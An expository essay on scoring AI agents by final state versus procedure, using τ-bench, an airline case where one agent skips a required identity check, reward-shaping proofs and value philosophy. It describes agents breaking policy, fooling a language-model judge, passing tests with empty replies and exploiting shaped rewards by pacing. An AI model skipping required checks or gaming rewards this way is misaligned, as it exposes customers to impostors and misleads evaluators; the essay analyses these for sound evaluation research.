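# Instrumental invariance in AI evaluation: when the same outcome should get the same score

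## How AI systems are scored, and the question about means

Instrumental invariance requires that two procedures that bring about the same world state receive the same score. A procedure is the whole course of action from a starting situation to a result, and a world state is a description of how things are once the procedure has ended. Anyone who scores only the final world state relies on this condition, because how that state was reached doesn't affect the score. Many tests of AI systems work this way, usually without their designers saying so. The idea that means matter only for what they lead to is much older than AI.

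The systems in these tests are AI agents. An agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) with tools to do things like query a database, send a message, run code or book a flight. It chooses an action, reads the result, and repeats this until it stops. Engineers call the software that runs this loop the harness. The AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) that a test of an agent always tests the model and the harness together.

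A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt, so that different systems are tested on the same tasks. Older benchmarks often consisted of questions with an answer key. Benchmarks for agents use tasks that take many steps to complete. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring program that compares the final outcome with a correct one prepared by the designers. The outcome is the state of the environment, which can differ from what the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

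### How a final-state check works

The customer-service company Sierra launched τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench") in June 2024, and it has become a standard test of whether an agent can help a customer from start to finish. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, built two settings for it, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Each setting has a database (the airline's holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations), a set of tools that read from the database or write to it, and a policy document with the rules the agent must follow. One of their airline examples runs like this:

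1. A second language model plays the customer. It follows an instruction, hidden from the agent, that fixes who the customer is and what she wants. Here she wants her latest reservation to go to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day, or failing that to cancel and rebook.
2. The agent reads the reservation. It is a basic economy ticket, which the policy does not let anyone change, but the customer bought it less than 24 hours ago and so may still cancel. The agent explains this and asks whether to go ahead.
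3. The customer says to just cancel it. The agent calls the cancellation tool, and the reservation's status in the database becomes "cancelled".
4. Once the simulated customer has nothing more to ask, it sends a stop signal and the episode ends.
5. The marking program compares the database as it now stands with the database that the correct changes would have left. The task's author wrote those changes down in advance.

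The score is the product of two factors, r = r_action × r_output, each of which is 0 or 1. The first is 1 when the final database is identical to the expected one. The second is 1 when the agent's messages contain specific strings that give the facts the customer needed. In a shop task about returning a water bottle, these strings are "54.04" and "41.64", the amounts the customer would save in two different ways. Nothing else affects the score, so an agent can look things up in any order, ask needless questions or skip a step that the policy requires and still get a 1 if the final database and the strings are right. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may be "necessary but not sufficient" for a successful episode, since an agent might issue a return without the explicit confirmation that the policy demands.

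The comparison makes sense only if each task has one correct ending. Yao and colleagues therefore tested each instruction with a trial agent, read the results and rewrote the instruction until they could find no ambiguity. They ran every shop task more than 40 times and rechecked those where the agent rarely or never succeeded. Some ambiguities remained. A later release, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, and *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) traces seven of those changes to policies that allowed more than one defensible answer. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in the successor benchmark τ²-bench because it found a loophole that served the customer better than the expected solution did. Expanding the list of acceptable endings would fix these faults, and the ending would still determine the score.

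Final-state checks are quick, cheap to run and repeatable, and an agent's pleasant manner does not affect the result. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, describes an agent that cancelled a reservation against policy. A language model that read the polite, smooth conversation passed the agent, but the database comparison failed it because the reservation should still have been there. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, which announced the new version in March 2026, applies the same principle to the new banking tasks, where success means the correct updates to the database, however convincing the conversation sounds. Scores on the older tasks have climbed. In the original experiments, gpt-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks, and according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, the leading models of 2026 routinely pass more than 80%.

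### Marking the ending or marking the steps

Outcome-only scoring checks only the final state, while process-based scoring also checks the steps. *EgoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work from first-person video, defines both formally. Each task comes with a set of necessary tool calls, τ\*, and the agent's run produces its own set, τ. The run succeeds by result if both sets lead to the same final database, and by process if τ\* ⊆ τ, meaning the agent made every necessary call. Joint success requires both.

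Even the joint test is loose. Set containment ignores order, so an agent that issued a refund before looking up the customer's identity would pass, provided the lookup was on the list. "Process-based" tests range in strictness from checking that some call occurred to closely examining everything the agent did and why.

Benchmark designers can keep a full record of an agent's steps and still leave it out of the score. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) splits the state of an episode into the world state (the databases) and the history (every action, observation and message). Task writers can use checks that inspect the databases or checks that inspect the history, for instance by matching the agent's actions against a list or testing a plain-language statement such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue." Yet *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that the main reward leaves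 out the action and communication checks in most tasks. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compares what various benchmarks explicitly require, and lists no criterion in the original τ-bench for the steps taken or for gathering the relevant evidence before a consequential action.

There is a decent reason not to grade the steps an agent takes. Anthropic's engineers found that tests requiring particular tool calls in a particular order are brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers had not thought of. They advise that it is often better to grade what the agent produced, "not the path it took". But the same guide includes an example test for a refund agent, meant to illustrate the range of available checks. To pass, the agent must resolve the ticket, process the refund and call a tool named verify_identity. An agent that paid the right refund to the right person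 without that call would fail.

### Two agents and one cancelled booking

That last possibility is worth setting out as a case of its own. A customer writes to an airline's support chat. She wants to cancel a booking and get her money back, and the airline's rules entitle her to both. The rules also tell the agent to confirm who the customer is before it touches a booking. (The requirement is an ordinary one: in the τ-bench shop, Yao and colleagues have the agent begin by authenticating the customer, through an email address or a name and zip code.)

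Two agents handle this request in separate runs. The checking agent asks for the email address on the account, confirms that it matches the record, then cancels the booking and refunds the fare. The skipping agent takes the booking number, then cancels the booking and refunds the fare without asking who is writing. In both runs, the person writing is the real customer.

Looking up an email address reads the database without changing it. Both runs therefore end with the booking cancelled and the same amount being refunded to the same card, so the two databases are identical. A final-state check passes both agents. Anthropic's example test, which requires an identity check, would pass the agent that made the check and fail the one that skipped it.

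Each verdict has some appeal. The customer has her money, the airline's records are correct, and it is hard to name anyone who is worse off because one agent skipped the question. But that agent broke a rule it had to follow, and it would have done the same for a stranger who had found the booking number on a discarded boarding pass.

Ethicists would describe what divides these reactions as the difference between final and instrumental value. A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable because of what it brings about. Many writers say "intrinsic" instead of "final", but *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) distinguishes the two. Intrinsic value, in the sense that goes back to G. E. Moore, depends only on a thing's internal properties, and it is a further question whether everything valuable for its own sake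 has value of that kind. An identity check looks like a clear case of instrumental value. Airlines want it because it keeps strangers out of other people's bookings, and no stranger was involved in this conversation.

Consequentialist moral theories assess choices "solely by the states of affairs they bring about", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*. A consequentialist specifies which states of affairs are good in themselves and judges a choice by how much of that good it produces. Deontology, the rival family of theories, forbids some ways of pursuing a good result, so the right act is sometimes not the one with the best consequences. A deontologist can say that the skipping agent wronged the customer even though nothing went wrong for her. A consequentialist who wants to give that agent a lower score has to look beyond the two matching databases,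 perhaps to the risk that the next person who writes in is an impostor.

### Result, procedure and system

Considering the next customer changes what the score measures. A score can measure at least three things. The first is the result, meaning whether the booking is cancelled and the right person has the money. The second is the procedure, in which case the missing question counts because the rules required the agent to ask it. The third is the system that carried out the procedure, in which case this conversation is only one piece of evidence about how the agent would handle others.

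People who build and study benchmarks have had to distinguish these in practice. Im had two annotators label 120 episodes of τ²-bench and asked them to judge separately whether the agent had handled the task correctly, complied with the policy, and been right to change the database or leave it alone. A single pass mark would not have shown which of the three the agent had failed.

Zhu and colleagues argue that a sound benchmark needs both outcome validity (a positive mark means the task really succeeded) and task validity (success means the agent has the ability the task was meant to test). The airline tasks in τ-bench lacked task validity. Some of them ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Its passing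 marks were correct about the state of the database but didn't measure its skill with airline rules.

Scores can also understate a system's ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that bugs in a test sometimes keep an agent from finishing a task it could otherwise do. Its staff increasingly read test transcripts as well as counting passes.

Moral philosophy makes a similar distinction about people. Alexander and Moore's *Deontological Ethics* distinguishes theories that guide and assess our choices from theories that assess what kind of person we are. A careless doctor can make a sound decision and still be careless. Someone who calls the skipping agent "worse" may mean that it acted wrongly in this conversation or that it should not be left in charge of bookings, and an argument for one claim does not by itself establish the other.

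The airline's two databases match in every entry. When two procedures bring about the same world state, must they receive the same score?

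## The axiom stated exactly

To state the condition exactly, take a fixed starting situation and let p stand for any procedure that someone might follow from there. Write o(p) for the world state that p reaches and E(p) for the score an evaluator gives it, which is a real number. Instrumental invariance is the following condition on every pair of procedures p and q:

If o(p) = o(q), then E(p) = E(q).

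Equivalently, two procedures may differ in score only if they differ in the state they reach. The function o maps each procedure to the one state it reached. A version for procedures that might end in several ways would replace o(p) with probabilities over states. The evaluator decides how much detail a state includes, and o(p) = o(q) means that the two states match in every included detail.

### The score as a function of the state

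The axiom has an equivalent form that is often easier to use. A score E obeys it exactly when there is a function V from states to numbers such that E(p) = V(o(p)) for every procedure p. An evaluator could then score any run by looking up its final state in a table of values.

To prove this, suppose first that such a V exists. If o(p) = o(q), then E(p) = V(o(p)) = V(o(q)) = E(q), so the axiom holds.

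Now suppose that the axiom holds. To construct V, we take each state s that at least one procedure reaches, pick such a procedure p, and set V(s) = E(p). The choice of p doesn't affect V(s), because if q also reaches s, then o(q) = o(p), and so E(q) = E(p) by the axiom. For states that no procedure reaches, V can take any value. Then V(o(p)) = E(p) for every p, as required.

The construction uses the axiom only to show that the choice of p makes no difference. Without the axiom, one state might have two scores, and a function of the state can return only one. So a marking program whose only input is the final state cannot break the axiom.

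The τ-bench score depends on the agent's messages as well as on the database. Two runs can leave identical databases and still score 1 and 0 if only one agent gave the customer the required facts. The score therefore satisfies the axiom if the world state includes what the agent told the customer, but not if the state is the database alone.

### Four procedures and three states

The table uses two rules to score four procedures in the cancelled-booking example, those of the checking agent and the skipping agent plus two new ones. The final-state rule gives 1 for a cancelled booking with a refund, 0.5 for a cancelled booking without one, and 0 for an unchanged booking. The identity-check rule gives the same scores, except that any agent that skipped the check gets 0.

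| Procedure | Tool calls | State reached | Final-state rule | Identity-check rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check email address, cancel, refund | 3 | Cancelled, refunded | 1 | 1 |
| Cancel, refund | 2 | Cancelled, refunded | 1 | 0 |
| Check email address, cancel | 2 | Cancelled, no refund | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Check email address, end the chat | 1 | Booking unchanged | 0 | 0 |

The four procedures make six pairs, and only the procedures in the top two rows share a state. The final-state rule gives both of them 1, so it satisfies the axiom. The identity-check rule gives them 1 and 0, which violates the axiom because V(cancelled, refunded) can't equal both. The axiom allows any scores for the other five pairs because their states differ.

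Whether a rule passes also depends on which procedures are compared. Without the second row, the identity-check rule passes too. If every agent in a test checks identity, no one can tell from the results that the marking rule breaks the axiom.

The axiom is weak in other ways. Scores of 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, read down the table, would satisfy it, although they give the top mark to the agent that left the customer with nothing. Giving every procedure a 7 would also satisfy it, because procedures that reach the same state would get the same score. V may give very different states the same score. τ-bench, for example, gives 0 to every wrong database, whether the agent changed one seat by mistake or cancelled every reservation in the system.

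The axiom does not determine which states are better than others. V could measure the customer's money, the airline's revenue or the welfare of everyone affected, so a utilitarian and an egoist can both accept the axiom and disagree about nearly every score. Someone who complains that a benchmark rewards the wrong ending is objecting to its V and may still accept the axiom. The axiom also doesn't require anyone to maximise V. An airline could use V to find the best procedure, accept any procedure that scores at least 0.5, or record the scores without acting on them.

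### Scores that add up over the steps

An evaluator can also add or deduct points after each of an agent's actions and total them at the end. In reinforcement learning, these points are called rewards, and a program learns by trying actions and adjusting its behaviour to collect more. Some of these totals satisfy the axiom even though every action contributes to them.

A fixed penalty per step violates the axiom. If 0.01 is deducted from the final-state score for each tool call, the checking agent gets 0.97 and the skipping agent gets 0.98, although both reached the same state. The penalty also favours the skipping agent, which broke the rule. An evaluator who wants to keep both the penalty and the axiom can make the number of calls, n, part of the state. The two runs then end in different states, so V(s, n) = V(s) − 0.01n can give them different scores without violating the axiom. The same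 repair would work for any score if the evaluator put the entire history into the state.

Real training tasks contain such penalties. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents on two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small navigation puzzles. The agent has to cross a nine-by-nine grid. It receives 1 − 0.9 × (steps/324) if it reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that arrives after 20 steps gets about 0.94, and one that takes 100 steps gets about 0.72. The state in their analysis consists of the grid and the agent's position and direction, but not the number of steps taken, so these two agents reach the same state if they arrive facing the same way, even though they receive different scores.

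Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a kind of per-step reward that behaves differently. Designers often add extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal, a practice called reward shaping. In potential-based shaping, the designer chooses a quantity F that has a value in every state (usually called the "potential" and written Φ). Ignoring discounting for now, the agent receives the change in F as an extra reward at each step.

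Let F be 0 while the booking stands, 0.5 once it is cancelled and 1 once the fare is back on the card. The checking agent earns 0 for the lookup, 0.5 for the cancellation and 0.5 for the refund, for a total of 1. The skipping agent earns 0.5 twice, also for a total of 1. An agent that cancels, reinstates the booking by mistake, cancels again and then refunds the fare earns 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

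For a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the total is

[F(s₁) − F(s₀)] + [F(s₂) − F(s₁)] + … + [F(s_T) − F(s_T−1)] = F(s_T) − F(s₀).

Every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the endpoints remain. Procedures that begin in the same situation share F(s₀), so the total obeys the axiom with V(s) = F(s) − F(s₀). *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to a conservative force in physics, such as gravity, where the energy needed to get from one point to another is the same along every route.

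Without discounting, these are also the only step rewards that work, at least if runs can stop in any state and every state is reachable from the start. Suppose the total reward depends only on where the run ends, and let F(s) be the total for any run from the start to s. Adding a step from s to s′ gives a run with total F(s′), so the reward for that step must be F(s′) − F(s).

An evaluator can therefore score every step and still have a total score that depends only on the outcome. But shaping does not fix a score that already violates the axiom. For example, adding shaping to the MiniGrid reward does not remove its penalty for steps.

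### Why discounting brings the length back

Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. A payment that comes t steps into the run counts for γᵗ times its face value, where γ is a number slightly below 1. To make the values in between cancel, the shaping payment has to become γF(s′) − F(s). On entering a state, the agent then earns γᵗ × γF for it, and on leaving at the next step it loses γᵗ⁺¹F, which is the same amount. The final state has no later step to cancel it. The total is

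γᵀF(s_T) − F(s₀),

and T is the number of steps in the run. With γ = 0.99 and the same F as before, the checking agent's three steps bring in 0.99³, about 0.970, and the skipping agent's two steps bring in 0.99², about 0.980. These are almost the scores that the flat charge produced. Jenner and colleagues therefore compare only runs with the same start, the same end and the same length when they define path-independence for finite runs. If they left out the length, they point out, hardly any reward function would qualify.

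A common fix is to set F to 0 in every state where a run can end. The total is then −F(s₀) for every completed run, however long it took. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, from a given start, shaping contributes "the same constant to the return of every policy." (A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the return is the discounted total.) The shaping total by itself is therefore a constant score, which satisfies the axiom trivially. Because it is constant, shaping doesn't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best unless the designer knows more about the task.

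Two runs can earn the same total shaping reward even when their individual steps earn very different amounts. One of the MiniGrid tasks has a line of lava across the grid, and stepping into it ends the run with no task reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar let F be the negative straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start and set to 0 wherever a run ends. Halfway to the goal, an agent earns about 0.5 in shaping for walking into the lava and about 0.12 for the best step forward. The shaping total for the whole run is the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so a perfect learner would never choose the lava. But the agents learned from individual steps, and this kind of shaping more than doubled lava deaths early in training.

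They also tried a bonus that rewards progress but doesn't penalize going backwards. Here the total depends on the path, since an agent can retreat and collect the bonus again. Pacing forever between two neighbouring squares earns about 2.0 after discounting, roughly as much as reaching the goal. No agent learned the task in 20 training runs with this bonus.

### Conditions with similar names

The name "instrumental invariance" has no known published source, though the condition is older than the name. Several conditions with established names sound similar enough to be confused with it.

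Procedure invariance comes from research on preferences, where a "procedure" is a way of finding out what someone wants. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (2006), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, describe it as the principle that equivalent methods of asking should yield the same order of preference. For example, someone who would choose gamble A over gamble B should also set a higher minimum selling price for A. People often violate this principle. They go mainly by the size of the payoffs when setting prices, but mainly by the chance of winning when choosing. Experienced gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino did the same. Instrumental invariance differs in that it concerns the procedures being evaluated, not the procedure a researcher uses to measure preferences.

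Language models also do badly on procedure invariance. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) reports a test that used five methods to measure five models' preferences over 15 outcomes. The part of a model's preferences that stayed the same across methods accounted for 2.7% of the variance in scores, and the part that changed with the method accounted for 18.6%. These results are not evidence about whether two routes to the same outcome should get the same score.

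Path independence, in the economist Charles Plott's sense, is a condition on choosing from a menu. If the chooser splits the menu into parts, chooses from each part and then chooses among the winners, the result should be the same as choosing from the whole menu at once. Some voting methods violate this condition. Suppose a committee prefers Ann to Bob, Bob to Cem and Cem to Ann, each by a majority. The winner of a knockout contest then depends on who meets whom first. Plott's condition requires different paths to lead to the same result, whereas instrumental invariance applies only once they have. A score that depended only on who won the knockout would satisfy instrumental invariance, however much the draw affected who won.

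Measurement invariance is a standard requirement in psychological testing. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) writes it as 𝔼[Y | θ, G] = 𝔼[Y | θ], where 𝔼 is an expected value, Y is the test score, θ is the trait the test should measure and G is the group a person belongs to. Among people with the same level of the trait, the expected score must not depend on the group. *Position* (2025) applies the idea to personality tests for language models and concludes that comparing their scores with human scores is invalid unless the test items measure the same thing in both. A test can satisfy instrumental invariance and still fail measurement invariance. Suppose two agents know airline rules equally well, but only one is fluent in the language of the simulated customers. A test that checks only the final database will give the same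 score to the same final state, but the fluent agent will reach the correct state more often and so have a higher expected score.

"Consequence invariance" is nearly the opposite of instrumental invariance, under which a score can depend only on what a procedure brought about. LawZero, an AI safety organisation, is trying to build a system that makes predictions but has no goals. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues require that the system's training stay the same whatever utility function is chosen over the downstream effects of its predictions. Training may reward a prediction for being accurate, but not for having led to something good.

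The condition closest to instrumental invariance is extensionality, which applies to scores for computer programs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) calls a score "extensional" if it depends only on the function that a program computes. Two programs that sort lists by different methods compute the same function, so an extensional score is the same for both. Instrumental invariance has the same form, with procedures in place of programs and world states in place of functions. But a function specifies an output for every possible input. The checking agent and the skipping agent respond differently to a stranger, so they compute different functions, and their extensional scores may differ even though their one conversation with the real customer ended the same way.

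### Axioms about outcomes and axioms about rules

That difference has a natural place in the framework of Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice and the Decision-Evaluation Paradox*. They describe a decision as a triple (x, f, y). The profile x is the situation to decide on, for instance a set of ballots, the rule f is a function from profiles to outcomes, and y = f(x) is the outcome. An axiom in their sense divides decisions into those that obey it and those that violate it, and they classify axioms by which parts of the triple matter:

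- A consequentialist axiom depends on the outcome y alone.
- A blackbox axiom depends on the profile and the outcome together.
- A procedural axiom depends on the rule f alone.

Other classes cover conditions on the profile alone, conditions on the rule and the outcome, and conditions that need all three parts.

Instrumental invariance is a condition on scores rather than an axiom of this kind, and it limits which of these axioms an evaluator may use. For a fixed starting situation, a pass/fail score satisfies it exactly when the condition for passing is a consequentialist axiom. Across many tasks, the right final state depends on the request, so a benchmark like τ-bench has to compare the final database with the one that suits the task, which makes its condition for passing a blackbox axiom. Abramowitz and Mattei consider only passing and failing and leave numerical values to future work,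 but the extension is easy. A numerical score satisfies instrumental invariance exactly when, for every threshold c, whether the score is at least c depends only on the state.

The checking agent follows a rule f that cancels bookings for their owners and refuses strangers. The skipping agent follows a rule g that cancels for anyone with a booking number. For the real customer, f(x) = g(x), so the two decisions differ only in the rule, the middle element of the triple. Both decisions satisfy the blackbox axiom "The right person must get the refund", but only the checking agent's decision satisfies the procedural axiom "The agent must follow a rule that refuses strangers". The framework cannot represent differences in method that never affect the response. Two agents that look up the same email address with different tools but respond alike to every possible customer count as following the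 same rule.

Abramowitz and Mattei give a similar pair of axioms from voting theory. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. "The outcome must be Pareto-optimal" is a blackbox axiom, and "the rule must be Pareto-efficient" is a procedural one. Anyone who follows either axiom when making decisions must always choose a Pareto-optimal outcome. The axioms differ only when used to evaluate a decision afterwards, because a rule that isn't Pareto-efficient can still produce a Pareto-optimal outcome in a particular case.

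Some axioms turn the gap between making and evaluating decisions into a contradiction, which Abramowitz and Mattei call the Decision-Evaluation Paradox. One of their sample axioms requires a group to use unanimity rule if Carl is voting and majority rule if he isn't. A group that follows this axiom is using a third rule, "unanimity with Carl, majority without him". An evaluator will therefore find that the group used neither unanimity rule nor majority rule, so it violated the axiom by following it.

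A blackbox axiom cannot produce this result. If a group chooses an outcome because the axiom permits it, an evaluator who considers only the situation and the outcome will always agree that the decision was permissible. Scores that obey instrumental invariance share this advantage, but they do not reflect the rule behind the outcome. Abramowitz and Mattei observe that a model trained only on pairs of situations and outcomes cannot learn to distinguish a blackbox axiom from a procedural one that permits the same outcomes, even if the training data covers every possible situation.

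## The argument from the value of outcomes

The definition of the axiom gives no reason to accept it. One reason comes from the theory of value, the part of ethics that studies which things are good and in what way. The argument has four premises:

1. Only states of the world have final value.
2. A procedure has value only as a means.
3. The value of a means depends only on the state it brings about.
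4. A score should report the value of the procedure.

If all four premises are true, two procedures that bring about the same state should get the same score. Let W(p) be the value of a procedure p and V(s) the value of a state s. The second and third premises give W(p) = V(o(p)), and the fourth gives E(p) = W(p). So E(p) = V(o(p)), and any score of that form obeys the axiom. The first premise explains where V comes from and why a procedure adds no value of its own. The conclusion would still follow if the evaluator turned W(p) into a letter grade, since equal values would get equal grades.

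Anyone who scores the checking agent above the skipping agent must therefore reject a premise or show that the two final states differ.

### Borrowed value

If someone asks why it is good to help people in need, one answer is that help meets their needs, which is good because it brings them pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses this example to explain why such questions have to end at something good in its own right. Everything earlier in the chain derives its goodness from that thing. An email lookup comes early in such a chain. It is good because it keeps strangers away from bookings, which is good because travellers keep their seats, and so on.

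G. E. Moore (1903) analysed this borrowed goodness in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica*. To call something "good as a means" is to judge that it will have a certain effect and that the effect is good in itself. The first judgment is about causes, and only the second is about value. Moore thought that moral philosophers had constantly confused the two, and that one result was the assumption that whatever is necessary must have intrinsic value (which other writers call final value). It is easy to make this mistake about the identity check, which can seem important for its own sake because the airline insists on it.

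But Moore supports the second premise only in part, because he thought that an action could also have intrinsic value. On his account, the right action is the one that has the most intrinsic value when counted together with its consequences. Suppose the consequences of both agents' runs are worth 10, and carelessness with someone else's account is worth −1 in itself. Then the checking agent's run is worth 10 and the skipping agent's is worth 9, although their consequences are identical. Moore also wrote that an obligatory action may have no intrinsic value, so his theory doesn't settle whether the second premise is true.

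Moore's test for intrinsic value was to imagine a thing existing "in absolute isolation" and ask whether its existence would be good. A universe that contained only one email lookup or one cancelled booking doesn't seem good. Moore also recognized that the results that justify an action may only be means to something valuable later. Nearly all final states in agent benchmarks are like that, and V measures what they are good for later. This works as long as everything good that a procedure leads to comes about through the recorded state. If the checking agent's question also reassured the customer that the airline guards her account, that benefit didn't come through the database state.

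The third premise gets some support from a worry about counting the same good twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in a chain of means from A to Z where only Z is good in itself, the earlier links add no value to the world, and nobody would gain or lose value by finding a shorter route from A to Z. The skipping agent found a shorter route. Suppose the refund is worth 10 to the customer and an evaluator credits every link in the chain with that amount. The checking agent would get 30 for three tool calls, the skipping agent would get 20 for two, and an agent that padded the job to ten calls would get 100, even though the customer gets the same 10 in each case.

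Some philosophers also count what a means prevents as part of its value. An aspirin can be good because it stops a headache, even if it causes nothing good in its own right. The third premise is compatible with this view. Both agents start from the same situation, so the same thing would have happened if neither had acted. Each agent's value is then V(final state) minus V(what would have happened if neither had acted), and the subtracted term is the same for both. The identity check prevented nothing in this conversation, since the real customer was writing. Chance is a better reason to doubt the third premise, because a procedure that ended well might easily have ended badly.

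### What Foot found compelling

Philippa Foot rejected consequentialism but wanted to explain its appeal. In a passage that Scheffler (1985) quotes, she attributed that appeal to a "rather simple thought": nobody can be right to choose a worse state of affairs over a better one. It is hard to deny this without seeming to want the world to go worse. The thought also seems to support the axiom. Both agents left the customer and the airline equally well off, so nobody can justify a lower score for the skipping agent by pointing to a worse result.

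The axiom, however, requires more than this. A rule could give 1 for a cancelled and refunded booking if the agent checked the customer's identity, 0.9 for the same ending without the check, 0.5 for a cancellation with no refund and 0 for an unchanged booking. This rule never ranks a worse state above a better one, but it breaks the axiom because it uses the identity check as a tiebreaker between runs that end equally well. Someone can therefore accept everything Foot found compelling in consequentialism and still score the two agents differently. To rule that out, the argument needs the stronger claim that only the state counts.

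At the end of *Utilitarianism and the Virtues* (1985), Foot attacks the idea of a best state of affairs, suggesting that there may be "simply a blank" where consequentialists see one. She notes that Aristotle did moral philosophy without ranking total states of affairs, and that John Rawls's account of justice does without such a ranking too. According to Voorhoeve, who interviewed her, she wanted to return the phrase "a good state of affairs" to its everyday use in describing what a benevolent person should want.

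If Foot is right, there is no overall V for the first premise to refer to. Benchmark designers don't need one, because they only need to know which states are better for some purpose, such as getting customers what they are entitled to. But the simple thought is much less compelling when "better" means "better for this purpose". A decent person often prefers a state that is worse for one purpose, for instance because reaching the better one would require wronging somebody.

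### Final value and intrinsic value

A defender of the second premise might argue that the identity check has no value in itself, since it would be pointless in a world without impostors, and that it is therefore merely a means. Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (2012, first published in 1983) gives a reason to reject the last step. She separates two contrasts that philosophers often merge. The contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness is about whether a thing has its value in itself or gets it from another source. The contrast between final and instrumental goodness is about whether people value the thing for its own sake or for the sake of something else.

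One of her examples is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan. Its value is extrinsic because it comes from the role the pan plays in people's lives, but its owner may still prize it for its own sake. The owner would not prize it that way if it were useless for cooking, so its usefulness is a condition of its final value, but that final value goes beyond the meals it produces. A procedure could likewise be more than a means even if its value depends on circumstances.

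The pan is also a problem for the first premise, since a pan is not a state of the world. Philosophers who believe that only one kind of thing has final value usually translate the value of other things into the value of that kind. W. D. Ross, who thought that facts have final value, would have said that the value belongs to the fact that the pan plays a certain role in someone's life. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this is backwards, because a state that involves a valuable object gets its value from the object. They suspect that people want the translation because of a mistaken belief that the only proper responses to value are to prefer it and to promote it.

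Whoever is right about frying pans, the translation doesn't help the axiom, because it works just as well for facts about procedure. "The agent asked who was writing" expresses a fact, and Ross could have given that fact final value as readily as any other. Someone can therefore hold that only facts or states of affairs have final value and still say that the checking agent's run contained one more good thing. The argument reaches its conclusion only if "states of the world" in the first premise means states as they are once the procedure is over, excluding how they came about. That claim is much stronger than the one Ross and his opponents were debating, and their arguments don't support it.

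### Valuable processes that are not mere means

The second premise also assumes that anything without final value must be valuable as a means or not at all. Langton (2007) gives a counterexample in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*. Rudolph values his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage, not for its own sake or for its effects. Langton concludes that instrumental value is only one kind of extrinsic value.

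The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds two cases that are closer to the airline's. A good medical test result is valuable because it indicates health, although it doesn't make the patient healthy. Lending a house to a struggling artist can be valuable because of the opportunity it gives him, even if he squanders it. The identity check may have value in both ways. It indicates that the agent follows its instructions, and it gave the airline an opportunity to catch an impostor, even though there was none. So the second premise looks false as it stands, even to someone who is sure that no procedure has final value.

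Martin Sandbu's "Valuing Processes" (2007) goes further and describes processes whose value depends on their function but isn't instrumental. Cooking dinner for a friend seems to be an example. The point of cooking is to produce a meal, and the friend wouldn't be touched if you chopped vegetables for an hour and threw them away. But the meal doesn't account for all the value, because the friend would still miss something if a restaurant delivered an identical dinner.

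A consequentialist can reply that the final states are different. The home-made dinner leaves the friend feeling cared for and the delivered one doesn't, so the cooking was a means to that feeling, and a description of the final state that included her feelings would show the difference. This reply handles many cases, but it works less well if the friend wrongly believes that the delivered dinner was home-made, because then she feels the same either way. Some consequentialists will say that nothing is missing in that case, and that the sense of loss is only a habit formed in ordinary cases, where being cooked for and being cared for go together. Others will count the cooking itself among the good things that the choice brought about. Consequentialism allows this, since "someone cooked for her friend" is a state of affairs. But this second reply does not defend an axiom about final states,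 because it places part of the value in what happened on the way.

How much this matters depends on the task. People don't value database lookups for their own sake, and a customer who wants to cancel a flight would gladly skip the conversation, so the second premise is close enough to true for that kind of work. It is much less plausible for an agent that tutors a child or plays chess to keep someone company. If the chess agent resigned on its second move, the user would win, as she might after a good forty-move game, but she would miss the game she wanted to play.

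### Scores have effects

A consequentialist has the most reason to accept the first three premises, but should reject the fourth, that a score should report the value of the procedure. Giving a score is an act, and if acts are good or bad because of their effects, then the right score is the one with the best effects, which may not be the accurate one.

Suppose an airline is training a booking agent by reinforcement learning, and the agent currently checks the customer's email address in half of its conversations. Every customer in the training set is genuine, so each run ends with the right person getting her refund. Let q be the share of conversations in which the agent makes the check. If all runs score 1, the average score is 1 whatever q is, so training doesn't favor checking more or less often, and q stays around 0.5, apart from some random drift. If runs without the check score 0 instead,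 the average score equals q, and training pushes q towards 1.

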